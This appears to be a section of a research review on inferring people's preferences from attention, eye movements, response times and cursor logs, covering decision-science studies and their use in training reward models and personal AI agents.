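People may also look at losses for reasons unrelated to how much losses matter to them. *The attention–aversion gap* uses data from several process-tracing studies to show that people pay more attention to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion. An agent that treated this extra attention as a measure of how much losses matter would conclude that nearly everyone is loss-averse. It would avoid this mistake by comparing a user's attention to losses with that of other people, because Pachur and colleagues' result concerns differences between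 people.

In another experiment, what people looked at was unrelated to what they chose. *Out of sight* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger, 2014) used a well-known problem in which 600 people face a deadly disease. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600. People usually prefer the certain programme when the outcomes appear as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes appear as deaths. This is called a *framing effect*.

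When the amounts and probabilities were in six separate Mouselab cells, 127 people showed the usual framing effect. Among those who saw lives saved, 59% chose the certain programme, compared with 39% of those who saw deaths. But the wording made no significant difference to how often people opened the cells or how long they kept them open. When the task had two extra cells that turned out to be empty, 41% of a new group of 79 people chose the certain programme under either wording, so there was no framing effect. Across the four versions of the task, looks mostly did not predict choices. The one clear exception was in the six-cell version, where people who chose the gamble had spent longer looking.

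This is strong evidence that preferences can shift without a visible change in search. It is weaker evidence against estimating weights from looks, because each person made only two choices and the amounts and probabilities hardly varied. In the laptop study, people made 20 choices with attributes that varied independently, so their looks were more likely to reflect what they cared about.

### What else draws the eye

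In the first version of the disease problem, each programme had a single cell. People spent 24.9 seconds on the gamble and 9.5 on the certain programme, but the gamble's cell held twelve words and numbers while the other held three. The longer time may therefore not mean that people were more interested in the gamble. They spent 2.1 seconds per word or number on the gamble and 3.2 on the certain programme.

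Position could have a similar effect. The rows of the laptop table were, from top to bottom, processor speed, screen size, hard drive, support, antivirus and price. Looks declined in that order, except that price, in the last row, ranked third. The weights from choices alone also tended to be larger near the top, so the looks could reflect position, importance or both.

Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, also found that people ignored more when they had four options than when they had two. Practice shortens search too. In the drinks experiment, average looking time per choice fell from 18.2 seconds on the first question to 10.3 on the last, while the share of that time spent on relevant information rose from 71% to 82%.

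Designers can separate most of these influences from importance, but each requires a different comparison:

| What changes looking | Example on a booking page | What would separate it from importance |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Price is always in the top row | Changing the order of the rows at random |
| Font size or colour | The price is large and red | Showing the same choices in several formats |
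| Reading difficulty | Baggage rules are longer than a price | Comparing the user with others reading the same text |
| Familiarity | The traveller knows what the route costs | Using values that nobody could know in advance |
| Practice | Each search is shorter than the last | Comparing shares of looking time instead of totals |

Familiarity is the hardest to deal with outside an experiment. A commuter who buys the same ticket every week may never look at the price, but may switch to the bus as soon as they hear the ticket price has gone up. An agent should check whether a person's past choices changed when prices did before it concludes that they don't care about a price they didn't look at.

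Some designs don't need data on looks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that, under its models, choices can reveal people's preferences on each attribute and how likely they are to pay attention to it, if an observer sees choices made with different sets of attributes on display. The paper suggests that online shops may already have such data, because shoppers filter products by attributes such as ratings or delivery time.

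### The newest attempts

Bansal presented *Integrating Attention and Response Time Data into Cognitive Psychology Models* at a July 2026 workshop at EPFL, a Swiss university. Its model tries to separate a person's stable weights from shifts between choices. He recorded the eye movements of people who each made 150 choices among three options. In the model, an option gains evidence from its weighted sum and from comparisons with the other options. A comparison on an attribute counts for more if the person looked at that attribute in both options. In the flight example, the traveller looked at the prices of A and C for 0.7 and 0.6 seconds, and at their layovers for 1.1 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives 0.42 for price and 0.88 for layover, so the layover comparison would count about twice as much in that booking.

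If shifts in attention explain why a traveller cared more about layovers on one day than another, accounting for them should give the agent a more accurate estimate of what the traveller usually cares about. Only that estimate would help the agent choose the next flight on its own, because the traveller would not have looked at any options yet.

Bansal and his colleagues are also testing how page design affects what people look at. Participants choose between two options with three attributes, and each choice appears in three colour schemes that make different attributes stand out. The options stay the same, so any difference in looking between schemes must come from the colours or chance. Early results show that the colours change the order in which people look at the attributes and how much they look at each one. The size of the effect depends on which attributes the person says are important,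 so a single correction for a bright red price would not suit every user.

For users without an eye tracker, Bansal's group has tried estimating attention from other people's eye movements. They ran the same choice experiment with ride-hailing and taxi drivers in a laboratory and online, but recorded eye movements only in the laboratory. They grouped the laboratory drivers by characteristics such as experience and working hours, calculated each group's typical pattern of attention, and assigned it to similar drivers online. Bansal reports that this improved the model even when it already let preferences differ between groups. The match was imperfect, since 36% of the laboratory drivers had less than four years' experience, compared with 10% of those online. This method also can't show how a user differs from others in their group, which is what a personal agent most needs to know.

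## Does the time taken show how strong a preference is?

Estimating a traveller's weights takes many choices, and adding gaze data takes an eye tracker, but measuring response time takes only a clock. Booking A over C shows only which flight the traveller prefers, while the response time may also show by how much.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne is probably more patient, because the choice seems to have been easier for her. But Bob may just be a slow reader, so the inference works only if strength of preference affects response times enough to be detected despite the other things that affect them.

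### Why close calls take longer

In the drift-diffusion model, two nearly equal options produce hardly any drift, so the evidence wanders until noise happens to carry it to a threshold. Call the strength of the preference *r*, and set the thresholds at +1 and −1. Leaving aside any effect of gaze, the model then gives two simple formulas:

probability of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*r*))

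mean time = tanh(*r*) / *r*

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *r* grows. The mean time is 1 when *r* is 0.

| Strength *r* | Choices of the preferred option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices barely distinguish a preference of strength 2 from one of strength 3. In 100 repetitions, the person would pick the other option about twice at strength 2 and probably never at strength 3. But the mean time falls by almost a third. If a toss-up takes this person 4 seconds on average, a choice at strength 2 takes 1.9 seconds and one at strength 3 takes 1.3.

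The two formulas combine into one. Let *Y* be +1 when the person picks the first option and −1 when they pick the second, and let *T* be the time. The average of *Y* is tanh(*r*), so dividing it by the mean time leaves the strength:

*r* = E[*Y*] / E[*T*]

At a strength of 2, this ratio is 0.964 / 0.482 = 2. People who choose consistently and quickly have strong preferences, and the sign of the ratio shows which option they prefer.

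These are averages, and individual response times vary widely. For the person in the example, the standard deviation at a strength of 2 is 1.3 seconds, so one quick answer is weak evidence of how strong a preference is. An agent would need around 30 answers at each strength to tell a strength of 2 from a strength of 3 with any confidence.

### What recorded times reveal

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the idea on choices about risk, delayed rewards and sharing money. In one experiment, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win $12 or lose $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who refused faster tended to be more loss-averse, as measured by all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). The time taken on one question therefore gave a rough ranking of people who had given the same answer.

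Decision times can reveal preferences even when nobody sees the choices. Very slow decisions occur almost only when a person is close to indifferent, while very quick ones occur at any strength of preference. Konovalov and Krajbich took each person's slowest 10% of decisions, worked out what preference would make someone indifferent between the options in each, and averaged the results. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on people's choices. This simple method did better than fitting a drift-diffusion model to the times, which gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.57.

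An agent usually knows what its user chose, so response time is more useful for judging whether the user would make the same choice again. When people faced the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. The difference was smaller for delayed rewards, with medians of 1.36 and 1.17 seconds respectively. An agent could reasonably treat a slow choice as weaker evidence of a preference, or ask again before relying on it. But most of these decisions took one to three seconds, and a booking that takes ten minutes may be slow for different reasons.

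Several studies have tested whether response times improve predictions of new choices. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, found that a drift-diffusion model that also used response times predicted food choices better than the usual logistic model. Without response times, the simplest drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions as the logistic model, so the improvement probably came from the times. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a similar advantage in consumer choices. The improvement was larger for new people than for further choices by the same people, so this result is more encouraging for a shop predicting what new customers will choose than for an agent with one long-standing user.

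### When the majority of choices misleads

The formulas above assume a particular kind of noise. Without an assumption like this, even a long series of choices may not show which option a person likes better. For example, a traveller who picks flight A over flight C on 60 of 100 occasions may slightly prefer A those 60 times and strongly prefer C the other 40, in which case C could be worth more to them on average.

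Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can settle the matter. Their theorem assumes only that people choose faster when they lean more strongly at that moment. If A is ahead of C at every time limit, counting only the choices made within that limit, the traveller prefers A on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Here are two travellers who both pick A 60 times:

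| Choices made within | First traveller: A | First traveller: C | Second traveller: A | Second traveller: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 24 | 30 | 38 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The first traveller prefers A. The second picks A more often than C, but picks A slowly and C quickly. Their choices of A may therefore reflect many weak leanings, and the theorem does not establish which option they prefer.

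Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can use response times to rank options that a person has never compared. Suppose the traveller has picked A in half of all their choices between A and C by the two-second mark, but has picked B in half of all their choices between B and C only by the three-second mark. Then they prefer A to B. Standard drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet the main theorem's condition, so the theorem covers the earlier formulas as a special case.

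The theorem requires many repetitions of the same choice, which few users would tolerate, but it has led to a practical method. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* used this method to predict new choices between gambles in two datasets, and it was more accurate than standard estimates of people's attitudes to risk. The method also drops the usual assumptions about how people value money, so response times may not account for all of the improvement.

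### Learning from simulated times

Developers of AI systems often train a *reward model*, which scores a system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula for choices is the same as the drift-diffusion formula above, up to a scaling factor, so developers can easily include response times when they fit the scores.

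Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, were the first to use response times in a bandit problem, in which a program decides what to ask next to find a person's favourite option in limited time. For each question, their program divides the average choice by the average time, then fits attribute weights to the results by linear regression. They expected this method to help most when preferences are strong. For example, shoppers skip most of the products an online shop recommends, so the skips reveal little about how much they dislike each one, but a slow skip suggests that the shopper almost chose the product.

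The program made fewer errors in finding the best option when it used response times, on problems based on three datasets of human choices. But Li and colleagues simulated the answers and times with a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so the test could not show how well the program works when real people depart from the model.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to reward models, where most pairs get only one answer. The program has to estimate the mean time for each pair from other pairs, and an error in that time makes the estimated strength wrong too. If the true strength is 2 and the program estimates the mean time as 0.60 instead of 0.482, the estimated strength is 0.964 / 0.60 = 1.61.

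They reduce this problem with an *orthogonal loss*, a training target built so that small errors in the intermediate estimates nearly cancel. It minimises the average of

(*Y* − (*T* − *t*) × *r*₀ − *r* × *t*)²

where *t* is the estimated mean time, *r*₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength, perhaps from choices alone, and *r* is the final estimate. The middle term uses the gap between recorded and estimated times to correct the answer. With *t* at 0.60 and *r*₀ at 1.6, the final estimate is (0.964 + 0.118 × 1.6) / 0.60 = 1.92. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two initial errors, so it shrinks quickly as either improves.

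Sawarni and colleagues prove that, given reasonable initial estimates, their method learns about as fast as one given the true mean times. For scores that are weighted sums of attributes, they also prove that the variance of estimates based only on choices grows exponentially with the strength of preferences, while the variance of their own estimates grows much more slowly. Their formulas imply that getting the same precision from choices alone would take 1.8 times as many answers if every comparison had a strength of 1, about 7 times as many at a strength of 2, and about 34 times as many at a strength of 3.

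The response times in these experiments were also all simulated, including those in a test with about 500,000 real pairs of AI-generated images, where a scoring model stood in for the people. In a smaller test where the threshold was unknown, using response times cut the squared error of the estimated scores by 29–50%. The loss from picking the worse option fell less, by 15% at the lowest threshold and 18% at the highest, because a program can misjudge the strength of a preference and still pick the right option.

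### Learning from recorded times

People differ in speed, so comparing one person's times with another's can mislead. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore uses only the order of times within a group of similar answers, such as those from one person. If someone answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the reward model learns to give the first pair the largest gap in scores and the third pair the smallest. The order, and so the training signal, would be the same if the third answer had taken 23 seconds.

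In simulations where each group had its own response speed, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% as much data to perform as well as a model trained on choices alone. A method that treated response times as directly comparable across groups did worse than one that ignored them.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful signal in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. This held even after the researchers ranked times within each annotator and grouped comparisons by length. Ranking comparisons by how far the four annotators of each one agreed worked much better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over choices alone. Annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not significant. The annotators had also rated several qualities and written justifications,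 and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time spent deciding. Times recorded without that work might be more useful, though they would still include a lot of time spent reading two long answers.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report the most encouraging result for a personal agent in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices without retraining. In simulations, its accuracy without response times fell from 92.5% for familiar types of people to 69.4% for an unfamiliar type. With response times, its accuracy was 90.5% for the familiar types and 87.5% for the unfamiliar one.

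They then used recorded choices and times from 42 people in Smith and Krajbich's study, who had chosen between gambles for snacks. These are the accuracies for people held out of training:

| Example choices from the new people | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With sixteen examples, including response times adds about seven points, a larger gain than going from eight to sixteen choices without them. However, like the earlier snack studies, this test relied on the participants' own ratings. Sun and colleagues also treated several held-out people as one new type, so the test is not quite the same as learning about an individual.

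They go further and call it fundamentally impossible to adapt to unfamiliar people from choices alone. Their proof covers only a simplified network that must convert choices into preferences by one fixed linear rule. An ordinary logistic regression could recover a new person's weights from enough varied choices, so the benefit of using response times is that fewer choices may be needed.

When a developer trains one model for everyone, the majority's choice can differ from the average preference. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer answer X, with a strength of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer Y, with a strength of 3. X wins 51% of the votes, but the average preference favours Y by 0.55. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover this average even if each person is anonymous and answers only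 once. The method gives fast answers a large weight and slow ones almost none. On simulated data and a recorded dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, it did about as well as a version given the true threshold, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data.

The method relies on everyone having the same threshold. If some people decide more hastily, their opinions will count for more than they should. Trying the method on language models would also require new data because, according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets do not include response times.

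### Slow for other reasons

Much of the recorded time is spent reading the options and pressing a button. If this adds 0.5 to every time in the first table, the estimate for a strength of 2 falls to 0.98 and the estimate for 3 falls to 1.20. Estimates for strong preferences are distorted most, because the delay makes up more of a short time. In Li and colleagues' simulations, leaving the delay in made little difference, but their program only had to find the best option, not measure how much better it was. A constant delay does not affect ResponseRank, because it leaves the order of times unchanged. A delay that varies with the length of the text does affect it, so Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by length.

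Sawarni and colleagues' formulas do not support their claim that their loss is barely sensitive to small errors in the assumed delay. An overlooked delay lengthens both the recorded times and the mean estimated from them, so it cancels out of the correction term and still biases the estimated strength. With a true strength of 2, a delay of 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.964 / 0.532 = 1.81, about the same error as without the correction.

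Distraction makes a few response times very long. Suppose the person who needs 4 seconds for a toss-up answers 20 questions of strength 2, but stops for 40 seconds during one of them to read a message. Their average time doubles, and the estimated strength falls by half. Ranking the times limits the error to one misplaced comparison, and capping long times also helps. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find answers people gave while distracted.

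Habit can make a preference look stronger than it is. A commuter who rebooks the same ticket in two seconds seems to prefer it very strongly, but may not have considered an alternative for years. None of these methods can distinguish a habitual choice from an eager one. Practice also speeds people up, so an agent should compare response times from the same part of a session.

Caution also varies between people and between decisions. A cautious person waits for more evidence, which the model represents as a higher threshold. Dividing the average choice by the mean time then gives preference strength divided by the threshold, so someone with a threshold of 2 appears to care half as much as someone with the same preferences and a threshold of 1. This may not matter for an agent with one user, because a constant threshold divides every weight by the same number and so doesn't change how the user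 trades dollars against hours. But it matters if the user is more cautious about a honeymoon than a business trip.

Finally, the model of response times may be wrong. Hellmann and Pachur, in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, note that researchers have done little to check how well the drift-diffusion model fits response times in choices between gambles. Bansal compares two ways of using times, which differ in how much they depend on such a model:

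P(choice and time) = P(choice, given the time) × P(time)

Fitting the whole left-hand side gives the most precise estimates when the model is right. When the model of times is wrong, the fit distorts the estimated preferences to match the times, and Bansal finds that it can predict choices worse than a model without times. Fitting only the first factor on the right avoids this problem and, in his analysis, predicts choices at least as well as ignoring times, whether or not the model is right.

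That safer method needs a model in which the response time helps predict which option wins. Bansal's example is a race model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach a threshold wins. In the simple drift-diffusion model, by contrast, the preferred option is as likely to win a slow choice as a fast one, for a given strength of preference. All the information that the response time provides about strength is in P(time), which the safer method leaves out. An agent using that model therefore has to rely on the model's account of response times or ignore them.

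## Do gaze and cursor records help to train language models?

Response times did not help Kaufmann and colleagues train a reward model on answers from language models, perhaps because a response time includes both reading and deciding. A record of where people looked or moved the cursor could help separate the two, and could show which parts of an answer they never read. Several groups have tried to use such records, but some of the resulting reward models were trained without any recordings of the people whose preferences they predict.

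### From a preference label to a trained model

A reward model learns from *preference labels*, each of which records the answer that an annotator, usually a paid worker or a volunteer, preferred out of two. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the *loss*:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

Here σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the reward model assigns a 69% probability to the first answer being preferred. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 1.17 if they preferred the second. After training the reward model on enough labels, developers have a language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning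 from human feedback.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the reward model. It uses the same loss but defines an answer's score as

score = *β* × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

where *β* is a constant, often 0.1. Reducing the loss therefore makes the language model more likely to write the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start.

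A record of how someone read the two answers could predict a missing label. Missing labels are common. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only 1–3% for users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Where a label exists, the record has to add information that the label lacks, for example by showing that the annotator was unsure.

### Reward models with generated gaze

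*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) presents GazeReward, a reward model that takes both text and gaze features as input. The features include the total time a reader spends on each word and the length of the first fixation on it. Nobody had recorded the annotators' eye movements, so two existing programs generated these features from the text. The programs were trained to predict reading behaviour from recordings of other people reading English texts, not judging AI answers.

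The researchers compared GazeReward with the same reward model trained on text alone. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score:

| Dataset | Language model underneath | Text only | Best version with generated gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
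| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Every version with gaze features beat text alone on both datasets. The paper reports relative gains of over 10%. The largest gain in the table is 17% in relative terms, or 9.1 percentage points, which is about 33 of the 364 test pairs. The last column slightly overstates the method's benefit because it shows the best of three or six versions. On a third test, RewardBench, gaze features raised Mistral's accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would get 50%, so nearly half of that gain only brought the model up to chance.

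None of these gains can come from what the annotators did while reading, because GazeReward has no record of it. The programs calculate gaze from the prompt and the answer, which the reward model already has, so two annotators who disagreed about the same pair would have identical generated gaze. The gaze features may still help by making something in the text easier to learn, such as which words are difficult. The extra layers that process them may also help, whatever numbers go in. Comparing the model with a text-only version can't distinguish between these explanations. Lopez-Cardona and her co-authors did not test whether a language model trained with GazeReward would write better answers, and left that for later work.

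*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows that such gains are hard to attribute to human attention. Readers take in about 3–4 letters to the left of the word they are looking at and 14–15 to the right. The reward model therefore spread each word's generated reading time over its neighbours, and learned during training how far to spread it in each direction. In the most accurate set-up on OASST1, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, and the reading time spread further to the right than to the left, as in human readers.

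But a version that spread the time equally in both directions reached 74.2%, nearly the whole gain. On HelpSteer2, the time spread further to the left. Smoothing a noisy input would explain most of these results without involving human vision. Lee and colleagues compared their method with GazeReward, not with text alone. They trained each model six times from different random starting points, and GazeReward's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across runs. That is almost as large as the gain over text alone in the first row of the table, which came from three runs.

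### What people do when they read two answers

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record how 24 people read AI answers. For each prompt, participants read and rated two answers, one after the other, and then picked one. The analysis covers 326 pairs from OASST1.

Readers spent longer per word on the rejected answers, whereas people choosing between snacks usually look longer at the one they choose. People can look longer at words because the words are confusing or wrong, as well as because they are interesting. The preferred answers were also longer, and people may skim long answers.

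The difference in reading time per word was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If such differences follow a bell curve, guessing the rejected answer from reading time per word would be right about 58% of the time. "Rejected" refers to the original dataset's labels, which volunteers provided. The readers' own choices matched those labels only 58% of the time, so the guess would not be a prediction of the reader's own choice. The recordings show that people read the two kinds of answer slightly differently, but not that they linger on answers they dislike.

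The same researchers generated gaze for these answers with one of the programs used in GazeReward. The difference in total reading time per word was about 40% smaller than in the recorded gaze. In the 107 pairs on which all the readers had agreed, the recorded gaze showed a significant difference on all three measures, but the generated gaze showed none. Generated gaze is therefore a weak substitute for recorded gaze, at least when it comes from a program that was not trained on data from people comparing answers.

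de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used cursor-revealed reading, with blurred text, instead of an eye tracker, which let them recruit 300 annotators online. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three people. In this study, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the annotator's own choice.

Annotators re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, the one they rejected in 25.4%, and the prompt in 26.1%. When they re-read anything, they finished on the chosen answer 74% of the time. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check before submitting, so the annotator may already have decided by then.

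Re-reading gives a fair guess at a choice nobody has seen. Suppose re-reading one answer were independent of re-reading the other. An agent that saw someone return only to answer A could then raise the probability that they will choose A from 50% to

0.384 × (1 − 0.254) / [0.384 × (1 − 0.254) + 0.254 × (1 − 0.384)] = 65%

Records of which words annotators skipped may be more useful for improving on labels. Annotators skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. A preference label applies to the whole answer, so a reward model trained on it can learn to reward or penalise a closing paragraph that the annotator never read. A log would show which paragraphs the annotator read before choosing. de Langis and colleagues suggest using skipped words in training, but they did not train a reward model, so nobody knows whether this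 would help. They also found that annotators who agreed had read about the same share of the text as annotators who disagreed, so skipping did not obviously make labels worse.

Some other reading habits did correlate with agreement. People who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). Returning once may be a sign of care, and returning repeatedly a sign of doubt. These links are too weak to judge an individual label by. With about 3,000 annotations, the test result for re-reading corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Disagreement also doesn't make a label wrong, because two careful readers can want different things from an answer.

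### Predicting preferences from a webcam and a cursor

Blurred text forces people to point at what they read, which ordinary chat programs don't require. Chang and colleagues left the text visible and recorded Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on their own computers. Each worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and rated the answers from language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. About ten times a second, the website logged the cursor's position and WebGazer's estimate of where the worker was looking. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, includes 695 comparisons between two answers shown side by side.

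The preferences were hard to predict from text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 53% of them correctly without training on the data, and reward models trained on the text reached about 55%. All the answers came from capable models, and the workers did not know the topics well, so many of the choices may have been nearly arbitrary. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, reached 64% when it also had features from the logs. These included how long the worker had spent on each answer and how far into it they had got, which is informative because people tend to finish answers they like.

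The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues trained a random forest on all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most before splitting the data to test predictions. They therefore chose the features partly using the test answers. With enough features to choose from, some will match the 695 answers partly by chance, and selecting those features inflates the test accuracy. Without any selection, the random forest reached 61%. Dropping useless features can also improve predictions on new data, so the true figure may lie between the two. The lower figure is still about five percentage points better than text alone, or about 36 of the 695 comparisons.

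That gain may not all come from the logs. The text-only models were neural networks, and a random forest with only text features, such as the length of each answer, would have been a closer comparison. When the researchers gave the selected features to one of the neural networks, it reached only 59%. Some of the features also cover the whole session, including the periods when workers were filling in their ratings. The workers had presumably decided by then, and the decision may have influenced where they looked, as in the snack experiments.

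The cursor features were more useful than the webcam's gaze features. Removing the gaze features from the selected set lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 62.7%, while removing the cursor features lowered it to 60.9%. Long answers did not fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the cursor over them to scroll, and for these answers cursor and gaze moved closely together. For short answers, cursor and gaze hardly moved together, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Much of what the cursor adds may therefore come from scrolling, which any chat program could log without a camera.

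Most chat programs show one answer at a time, and the logs were much less informative in that setting. When the random forest predicted the score from 1 to 5 that a worker gave to a single answer, it explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers rarely varied their scores within a session, so there was little to explain, but an agent with one user would face the same difficulty.

### Training on predicted preferences

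Chang and colleagues then tested whether better predictions lead to better language models. They trained eight small models to imitate all the answers in the dataset, then trained them further with DPO on labels from different sources. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's answers to 300 prompts before and after DPO, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy in predicting workers' preferences | Average gain from DPO |
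|---|---|---|
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |
| Neural network, text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Neural network, text and selected features | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, selected features without cursor | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, selected features without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, all selected features | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Labels predicted from cursor data without gaze produced nearly three times the gain of text-only labels. They also did better than the workers' own choices. This is surprising because the random forest that predicted the labels had learned from those choices and matched them less than two-thirds of the time. If the result holds, it is the clearest case so far of process data improving on a choice rather than just predicting it. One possible explanation is that a model trained on many noisy choices smooths out some of the noise.

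The comparison with the workers' choices isn't fair, though, because the training methods differed. The predicted labels came with confidence scores, and Chang and colleagues used a variant of DPO that gives more emphasis to labels the reward model is sure about. The workers' choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them, and they attribute the small gain to this. Asking workers how sure they were would have allowed a proper test. The text-only labels got the same variant as the cursor-based ones, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.35 is more informative.

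That difference is still hard to interpret, because more accurate labels didn't always produce larger gains. The most accurate labels, from gaze and cursor together, produced a gain of only 0.19. Chang and colleagues suggest that the random forest fitted noise in the webcam data. Chance in training could also be responsible, because each average covers 300 answers from each of eight models, which implies that each model was trained only once on each source of labels. The cursor-based labels produced larger gains than the text-only ones on six of the eight models, but the text-only labels produced about twice the gain on the other two, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

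All eight models have between one and four billion parameters, and one of them, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. They learned from answers written by much stronger models, so the experiment doesn't show whether cursor data would improve a model that already writes as well as the stronger ones.

The researchers also paid people to check GPT-4.1-mini's judgements, using answers from Llama 3.2 3B to 30 prompts. The human judges rated Llama's answers 0.38 points higher after it was trained on labels from gaze and cursor together, but no higher after it was trained on text-only labels. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of these answers had risen by the same average, 0.47 points, for both versions. The human ratings support the use of reading logs in general, but the check was small and did not include the cursor-only version, which had produced the main reported gain of 0.35.

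### Switching between images as a sign of doubt

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) collected confidence ratings, which IFLLM lacks. Thirty people each made 60 choices in front of a laboratory eye tracker. For each choice, they looked at a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side, picked the image they preferred, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers tested their predictions on people whose data they had not used for training, which is a stricter test than predicting new choices by the same people.

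The last image a person looked at matched their choice 76% of the time, and adding 22 other gaze features did not improve the prediction. Those features alone predicted 68% of choices. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end.

By their own figures, the 68% may also depend on looks that followed the decision. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. In the last second before the key press, the share of looking that went to the chosen image rose from about 50% to about 80%. If the rise was steady and people looked only at the images, the chosen image got 0.65 of that second and the other got 0.35. This difference of 0.30 seconds is more than enough to account for the 0.17. The viewing times still include that last second even when the location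 of the last look is removed from the features.

Gaze was more informative about confidence. The number of times people switched between the images distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Longer trials leave more time for switching, but people also switched at a higher rate when they were unsure, 0.38 times a second with low confidence and 0.31 with high. This fits PreferRead's finding that annotators who went back and forth between two answers disagreed more.

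Papadopoulos and colleagues call it premature to train reward models on gaze alone. Anyone who can show a person two images can ask which one they prefer. The researchers instead recommend using gaze to judge labels, by giving confident choices more weight and dropping doubtful ones or sending them for review. This would improve on using the choice alone, but they have not yet trained a model this way. Their method would also have to beat asking annotators how sure they are, which takes one key press and no eye tracker. Kaufmann and colleagues found that annotators' stated confidence hardly improved a reward model for language model answers, and guessing confidence from gaze with 66% accuracy seems unlikely to do better.

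### Answers that nobody has read yet

A reward model that needs a reading log as input can't score an answer until someone has read it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model's new answers each need a score. Chang and colleagues point out that developers would have to show these answers to users in every round of training. In their experiment, they avoided the problem by predicting preferences only for answers that workers had already read, and then using direct preference optimization (DPO).

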